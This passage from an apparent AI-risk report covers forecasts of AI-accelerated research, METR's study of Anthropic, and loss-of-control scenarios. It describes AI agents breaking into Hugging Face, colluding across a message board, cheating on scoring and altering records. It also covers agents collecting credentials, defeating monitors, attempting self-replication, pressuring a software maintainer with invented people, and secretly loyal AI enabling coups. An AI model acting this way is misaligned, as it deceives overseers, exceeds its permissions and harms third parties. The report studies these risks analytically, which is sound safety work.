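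The forecast behind the story extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon for programming to the point where models could replace human programmers. It predicted that the horizon's growth would keep speeding up and that by 2027 models would be doing tasks that take people years.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, acknowledges that the published curve did not match the trajectory their model gave for the scenario. METR's measured horizons advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one. Progress was therefore well behind the scenario or slightly ahead of it, depending on which curve is used.

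*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes two deeper problems that correcting the graph didn't resolve. Nobody knows how long a horizon a model needs to replace programmers, or whether any finite horizon is enough. People also disagree strongly about how much the horizon's growth will speed up, and different answers lead to very different dates.

Naam compares the scenario's time horizons, meaning the length of task that AI can complete, with those for research tasks inside companies. At 80% reliability, the scenario's horizons were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. A factor of 111 is almost seven doublings, or about two years of progress at METR's latest doubling rate. Part of the gap comes from comparing tidy test tasks with messy work, but research at an AI company is messy too, so the internal figures are closer to the ability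 the scenario depends on.

Other critics doubt how such scenarios end. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that the scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science but only a few vague paragraphs on how everyone dies. Kaveh argues that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however clever the planner. This is a good objection to the 2030 date for the takeover, but it doesn't affect the forecast of faster research.

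### How the authors revised it

The forecasters have moved their dates both earlier and later. They now use two milestones. An *automated coder* is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI.

| Date | Main reason for the forecast | Result |
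|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | A new model of AI progress | Kokotajlo expects full coding automation in 2029, Lifland in the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Faster growth in time horizons | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | How much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue | Dates get slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | METR's study of Anthropic | All the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

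New measurements explain only part of the April change. According to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a constant 4-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lowering it was a judgement about what the horizons mean, and someone with the same data could reasonably have rejected it.

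### How its predictions have scored

Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised this estimate to about 75%. They grade their own work, but they published every prediction in a spreadsheet and chose an averaging method that gave a less flattering score than the alternative.

The individual results varied widely:

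- On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after the scenario's date.
- AI sped up the companies' own research less than predicted.

Most of the descriptive predictions, such as unreliable personal assistants and increasingly independent coding agents, were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the step from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected it somewhat later than that, because they thought growth in computing and staff would slow.

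The prediction about research speed mattered most to the scenario, and by November the authors thought it had gone from behind schedule to ahead. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help, a level reached five months earlier than in the scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast, from August, gave less than a 4% chance of this happening by November. Their estimate relies mainly on one study of one company, so it depends heavily on that study's quality.

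### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied computing credits but did not pay METR. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025.

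The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report.

| Method | Pace since October 2025 relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
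| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make an ordinary recovery look like acceleration.

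Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change in the trend. The public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the internal models make this reading untenable. They do make a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but the lower estimates in the table still allow that change to be fairly small.

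METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the forecasters' figure. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but thinks causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share and that Anthropic's staff did not agree on it.

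In informal polls, staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, with good reason. In an earlier experiment, METR (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing the tools made them faster. Later models sped programmers up, but the experiments became unreliable. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some programmers declined to take part, or held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. Others ran several agents at once, so the time per task no longer measured their output.

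Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the details "could accelerate other AI developers". That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

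METR has contradicted Anthropic before, which makes its judgement more credible. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that its models posed very little risk from automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but called the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

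### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) describes its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Overall progress must be at, or about to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing or other inputs.

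In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under 2, and that the company thought the true figure was probably lower but might exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

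In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic wrote in its November stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

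Both conditions are open to argument. METR's central estimate is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of a doubled pace, but 1.7 is too low if AI alone has to double it. The policy's baseline is the fastest earlier rate, while METR used an average that may have been unusually low. The policy also refers to overall capability, whereas the index mostly covers tasks that computers can mark.

Even a precise definition wouldn't settle the question, because a factor of 2 lies well inside METR's range of uncertainty. Cotra's reading is reasonable for deciding on precautions, since the policy allows Anthropic to act on progress it expects. But the public evidence is too weak to show that AI has already doubled the pace of progress.

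### Evidence from Google and OpenAI

METR studied only Anthropic. Naam found that the research tasks AI can do at Google and OpenAI are far shorter than forecasts such as *AI 2027* assumed. This is evidence against using test scores to measure how much of a company's research AI can do. It doesn't refute METR's result, because AI can speed up research without doing long tasks on its own.

OpenAI's results are uneven. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, however, agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they also failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for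 the software that runs models. Agents that need human direction can save researchers a lot of time, but they can't sustain a cycle of AI improving AI on their own.

### Tests of research judgement

AI research also requires choosing which questions are worth asking. Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind in METR's November update. Models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR staff rated none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It may take months to learn whether a research direction is good, so companies can't easily train models to choose good ones.

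These results suggest that AI's judgement lags behind its programming skill. But neither task involves choosing experiments for training a better model, an area where companies have plenty of past results to learn from.

### How much faster must researchers become?

Cotra calculates how much faster methods must improve for the pace of AI progress to double. Progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better methods. If each contributes half and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If methods contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

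Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, research speed is the square root of the product of labour and experimental computing. With the same computing, a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about 10 because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that staff reported, though the poll is too informal to confirm the model.

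The outlook is very different under the stricter assumption that researchers spend half their time waiting for experiments and AI speeds up only the other half. The invented figures below compare the two assumptions.

| Speed-up in researchers' own work | Research speed, square-root model | Research speed, half the time waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 1.8 times |
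| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

The two columns are close at first, so we can't tell from early results which assumption is right. In the last column, research can never be more than twice as fast, and the loop soon stops. Good judgement could move a company towards the square-root model, because researchers who choose better experiments need fewer of them and so are less limited by a shortage of computing.

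Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* computation, but that is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, AI caused less of the acceleration, which will last only while the company can keep adding computers.

Tadepalli also questions the step from automated AI research to AI that beats experts at everything. AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, but progress in other fields may depend on data that somebody has to collect. In the biological scenario, models may still lack laboratory data even if AI research becomes ten times as fast. Programming and hacking are more likely to speed up along with AI research.

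The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Both forecasts depend heavily on the assumptions that the speed-up will compound and that it will carry over to other fields. METR's study is mainly evidence that AI research has already sped up.

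### Which measurements would reveal a bottleneck?

OpenAI has begun to publish the kinds of figures that could answer this. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) covers code changes, experiments, how researchers spend their time and a company version of the Epoch index. An analyst can compare how these change:

- **Code increases but experiments don't:** computing, or the time experiments take, is probably the limit.
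- **Experiments increase but the index doesn't rise faster:** researchers are choosing poor experiments, or good ideas are getting harder to find. If scores on tests of research judgement improve without faster progress, harder ideas become the likelier explanation.
- **The index rises faster only when a company adds computers for experiments:** the acceleration comes mostly from computing.
- **The index keeps accelerating with a steady supply of computing:** the loop is compounding, and no bottleneck is strong enough yet to stop it.

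This works only if the index includes unreleased models and enough hard tests. Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to saturation, which could hide a real acceleration.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That is the most worrying finding in the study, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. If Anthropic published just its yearly growth in experimental computing and the share of time its researchers spend waiting for results, outsiders could begin to test whether a one-time gain or a compounding loop better explains its progress.

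## Worked case: loss of human control over AI agents

AI companies that use agents to speed up their research run many of them at once, and people can't read everything the agents do. In this scenario, agents act against their operators' wishes and nobody stops them in time. Unlike the biological and hacking cases, it doesn't need a person who wants to cause harm. It has four steps:

1. Agents do something that their operators don't want.
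2. They gain access or resources that nobody gave them.
3. They continue because people don't notice, or notice but can't stop them.
4. They cause harm on a catastrophic scale.

The first three steps distinguish this scenario from the earlier cases. The fourth could be any of the harms in those cases, such as a long blackout.

### Means, motive and opportunity

An agent that is able to copy itself across the internet does no harm if it never tries, or if its operators switch it off as soon as it does. Three questions, familiar from detective stories, therefore form the framework of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May:

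- *Means*: what harmful actions could agents take?
- *Motive*: might they attempt them?
- *Opportunity*: could an attempt succeed, given the safeguards?

"Motive" here means propensity and doesn't imply that an agent hates anyone or wants to be free. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects that calling agents "rogue" treats software as if it were human and obscures important issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but researchers can study what agents tend to attempt without settling whether agents want anything.

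An invented example shows how the three combine. Suppose a company gives its agents a million tasks a month. An agent attempts something seriously unauthorised on one task in 10,000, and safeguards miss one attempt in 100. The company has one uncaught attempt a month. An equally capable model with 100 times the propensity would produce 100. A more capable model with the original propensity might also produce more, because it could get past the safeguards more often.

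### What self-replication tests leave out

The best-known record of AI agents' means of escaping human control comes from the AI Security Institute. In its self-replication tests, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These figures cover 11 of the 20 tests in a set called RepliBench and span four stages: obtaining a copy of the model's parameters, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto the new hardware, and keeping the copy running.

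A model that averages 60% across the stages may complete the whole process much less often. If it succeeded at each of four stages 60% of the time, independently, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Uneven success rates lower that chance further. A model with rates of 90%, 90%, 30% and 30% has the same average but would complete all four only about 7% of the time. The real results were also uneven, as models did best at getting money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves and keep the copies running.

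The tests also simplify the real tasks. A real agent would have to complete the stages in order without anyone noticing, while banks and cloud companies look for suspicious customers. The institute concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen any model try spontaneously.

These results could be too reassuring for two reasons. The institute's methods for detecting deliberate underperformance were less accurate on a larger model with a harder task, although the institute had not caught any model underperforming unprompted. The results are also more than a year old. If hacking time horizons have kept doubling every 4.7 months since summer 2025, they have grown roughly tenfold. Some of the same skills would help with the later stages of self-replication.

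### METR's assessment of four companies

METR studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

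METR had evidence on all three questions:

- **Means:** Agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.
- **Motive:** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took extreme actions to gain long-term power.
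- **Opportunity:** Monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and a skilled attacker could defeat them.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected agents to become substantially better at this within months.

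The evidence on monitoring is mixed. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving agent and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks current models would find this very hard because monitors can read their reasoning, and monitors with access to the researcher's notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. But AISI has found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning. Both could be right, since a quick shortcut may need no written plan while a long secret operation probably does. If so, monitoring would work better against a large rogue deployment than against everyday cheating.

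METR acknowledges several limits on its independence. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't know whether one with worse results did. Companies could also remove private details, and METR disclosed a removal only if it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. METR needs good relations with the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. But unlike in some of METR's earlier work, the companies had no right to approve the final report. The report is good evidence about the four companies in early 2026, but it doesn't show that other companies' agents were equally limited.

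### The break-in at Hugging Face

Four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

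The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. In each ExploitGym task, an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another during the incident.

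Many agents soon got the proof by cheating, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they got it. METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scoring system didn't check how agents got the proof, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Some refused, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed interest in altering those records, and about 7% managed small alterations. In every case METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scoring rather than people.

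OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some training, locked away the research model and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

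METR's investigation covered only dates chosen by OpenAI, which left out the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR had six days on site and more than a thousand very long records, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that it gave a misleading account. The count of agents involved is more reliable than the explanations of why they acted.

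### Which steps did the break-in show?

| Step | Evidence from July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents do something unwanted | Yes. Over 90% of the agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. |
| They gain access or resources | Partly. They got into Hugging Face's servers and took control of an OpenAI research cluster, but they still ran on OpenAI's computers. |
| People don't notice or can't stop them | Partly. OpenAI took 11 days to uncover the activity, then shut it down. |
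| They cause catastrophic harm | No. They obtained some private data and credentials. |

The delay was due more to OpenAI's failure to follow up warnings than to the agents' stealth. Agents first left messages for one another on 12 May, during training. One of OpenAI's teams noticed such activity in late May. On 4 July the agents caused an outage, and staff repaired the system without realising what the agents had been doing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's finding that agents were poor at stealth may therefore still have been true in July, but their poor stealth offered little protection when nobody was watching closely.

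The incident also fits METR's conclusion that agents couldn't make a rogue deployment robust. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators METR identified, and the attack lost momentum. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent trying to copy its own model to outside computers, which would have been the clearest sign of the self-replication that the AI Security Institute tests for. The agents pursued a test score, and nothing in either account suggests that they wanted to keep running after the test.

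However, agents can be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake. Some of the agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This is a small example of instrumental convergence. A more capable group with an equally trivial goal might have gained access to something more important than a company that hosts AI models.

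### How much does propensity differ between models?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report doing so.

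The table includes some results from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost 80 times the lowest, and the model with the lowest rate is one of the most capable in the world. AISI thinks the way developers train a model strongly affects how often it cheats. Developers can apparently make a model more capable without making it cheat more.

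Even a low rate of cheating produces many incidents when companies use agents heavily. If the chance of cheating is 0.8% per task and tasks are independent, there is a 55% chance of at least one case in 100 tasks. Most cases would be harmless, but cheating may be related to worse behaviour. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously.

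A low rate on ordinary tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of the model with the lowest rate in the table made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The test was entirely simulated, and the model's hacking filters were off. The later version may behave better, but Gray Swan's figure doesn't show that it does.

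Agents can also lead one another to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

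These results help explain how a message board that one agent started could draw in hundreds of others. Multiplying one agent's cheating rate by the number of agents can therefore badly underestimate the risk. The invented example of a million tasks treated every attempt as independent, but one attempt that other agents can see may lead to many more.

### Does the misbehaviour come from the test set-up?

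Agents may misbehave in tests because testers strongly encourage it. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, told them to hack and omitted the safeguards that its customers' agents have. When it later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software from ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

Clearer instructions help too. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Forbidding cheating and threatening automatic failure cut the cheating rate by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning.

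AISI had a serious incident of its own in July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those 10 runs, about a fifth of all its runs in the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

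AISI accepts part of the blame. It had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters, and a mistake in some runs led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents understood that their actions were real.

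Incidents outside formal tests are the best reply to the objection, though most of them are minor or poorly documented:

- OpenAI's agents first communicated without permission during training, two months before the break-in. Moody describes another case in which agents took over an old German-language wiki to work together and impersonated its administrator.
- The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Some came from METR's own tests, and others from companies' public and private reports.
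- Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 complaints from users about agents. They include 622 destructive actions and 237 cases of unauthorised access.

An AI model sorted the user complaints, and nobody has verified them all. It rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble, so the complaints can't be used to calculate how often trouble occurs. They suggest that agents exceed their instructions in ordinary work, mostly because they are too eager to finish. They provide little evidence of anything like the Hugging Face attack, and AISI also sees no clear sign of such behaviour in its own incident outside testing.

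The objection is therefore largely right about how often serious misbehaviour happens, and forecasters shouldn't apply the rates from hacking tests to customers' agents. But it is much less reassuring about the scenario as a whole, because companies train and test their most capable models before adding all the safeguards that customers get, so the unusual conditions occur wherever a new model is developed. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also leave the safeguards off.

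The most useful missing figure is how often agents attempt serious unauthorised actions during everyday work inside AI companies. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026. If the companies let it publish that rate and how long they took to notice and stop each attempt, outsiders could see whether oversight is improving faster than the agents' ability to escape it.

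## Scenarios that capability tests cover poorly

In each worked case, researchers could test AI models on at least one step that now helps to prevent a catastrophe. Other scenarios depend less on what AI can do than on who uses it, what they use it for and how far people come to rely on it. A model that could run a ministry has no effect on a country until a government puts it in charge of one. A much weaker model could contribute to a war if a general trusted its advice at the wrong moment. Grey and Segerie class several such dangers as *systemic risks*, which can arise even if no single AI system behaves badly.

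### Mass persuasion

Persuasion is fairly easy to test, because researchers can ask people what they think before and after a conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In most experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a person arguing for the policy, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the shift in points, relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

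| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. AI's lead may be smaller in speech, where listeners can't take in 300 words at once.

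AI also beat canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for the canvassers.

Five to ten months later, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new decision about donating.

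These experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion that happened only when the subject came up naturally. They gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they secretly switched some participants to a version that argued against those participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others kept the ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

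Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was clearer but only a tenth as large as the open effect.

Part of the gap arose because four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features that encouraged conversations about the economy. Adjusting for this doubles the covert effect but leaves it at about a fifth of the open one. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

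Timing probably matters too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen the argument days or weeks earlier. Attitude shifts in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues shrank by about 85% within months, so comparing 1 point with 21 probably overstates the difference in lasting influence.

To manipulate a whole society, someone would need reach as well as skill. The AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible British voters used a chatbot to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. If all of those voters had an open conversation that shifted support by 21 points, and the effect lasted until polling day, national support would shift by 2.7 points. With the covert effect of 1 point, it would shift by 0.13 points. Both results are probably too high for that share of voters,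 because views on parties are usually firmer than views on basic income. However, more people may use chatbots in future elections. A shift of 2.7 points could decide a close election, but it would not give anyone control over what a country believes.

A company could try harder to persuade users than the researchers did. The institute found that training a model specifically to persuade increases its persuasiveness more than making it larger does. But users may notice, since even with the restrained version, the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

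The number of people reached matters much less if the target is a handful of officials or the staff who monitor an AI system. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a model with harmful goals could try to influence the people who audit it. The effect of one conversation matters more in that scenario, although trained auditors may be harder to persuade than paid survey participants.

Two series would make a useful record of AI persuasion:

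- **The shift per conversation**, on the same issues and with the same set-up for each new model. The AI Security Institute's researchers have run several large experiments and the institute plans regular editions of its trends report, so it is well placed to keep this series.
- **How often chatbots argue for a political position in ordinary use.** The available data are fragments. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when elections or voting made up 0.51% of American conversations with Claude and politics more broadly 5.75%. These are shares of topics rather than of attempts to persuade. Outsiders could also put the same political questions to chatbots every month and check whether the answers begin to lean one way.

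### Seizure of power by a small group

People who plan a coup have always needed other people to carry it out, and soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

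- **Loyal replacements:** A head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalties:** The people who build an AI system train it to serve them secretly. For example, military robots could pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
- **Exclusive access:** A few people in an AI company or government keep the most capable models to themselves. They use them for weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over.

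Researchers already track hacking closely and could track persuasion as described above. They have much less evidence on strategic planning, where METR found agents weak in early 2026. Weapons development is harder to follow from outside because governments keep much of the work secret.

But a rising score on any of these doesn't show whether a coup is becoming easier. If everyone gets the same hacking ability at the same time, nobody gains exclusive access. The more relevant measure is the gap between the best model a few insiders can use and the best one available to everybody else. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a six-month lead means the insiders' model has a time horizon about 3.2 times as long as that of their rivals' model. If AI research doubles the pace of progress, the same lead makes it about 10 times as long.

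The AI Security Institute's estimates of the lag between open and closed models cover part of this gap. They start when a company releases a closed model, so they leave out the time when only the company's staff could use it. If companies reported the date staff first used each model, outsiders could calculate that time.

A record of obedient AI replacing people who could refuse orders would count the armed systems and official posts where AI can act without such a person. Armed forces and ministries have most of this information and have reasons to keep it secret. Secret loyalties are even harder to track, because the builder can design the system to pass the tests. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a system has no secret loyalty, unless independent auditors can also examine how the builder trained it.

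Many powerful people would probably try to prevent such a coup, because almost everybody would lose from it, including most of the elite. But resistance takes time to organise, and courts and parliaments might respond too slowly if a small group gained its advantage within months. The group might also gain much of that advantage through lawful appointments and purchases that nobody recognises as part of a coup.

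The physical requirements are a better reason to think the danger is not immediate. A ruler who wants to do without soldiers needs many reliable autonomous weapons, and the record of language models contains almost no evidence about such weapons. A group with exclusive access to advanced AI needs fewer machines, especially if it can use hacking and persuasion to gain control of existing forces.

### Nuclear escalation

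Researchers have tested how language models behave as national leaders in simulated crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

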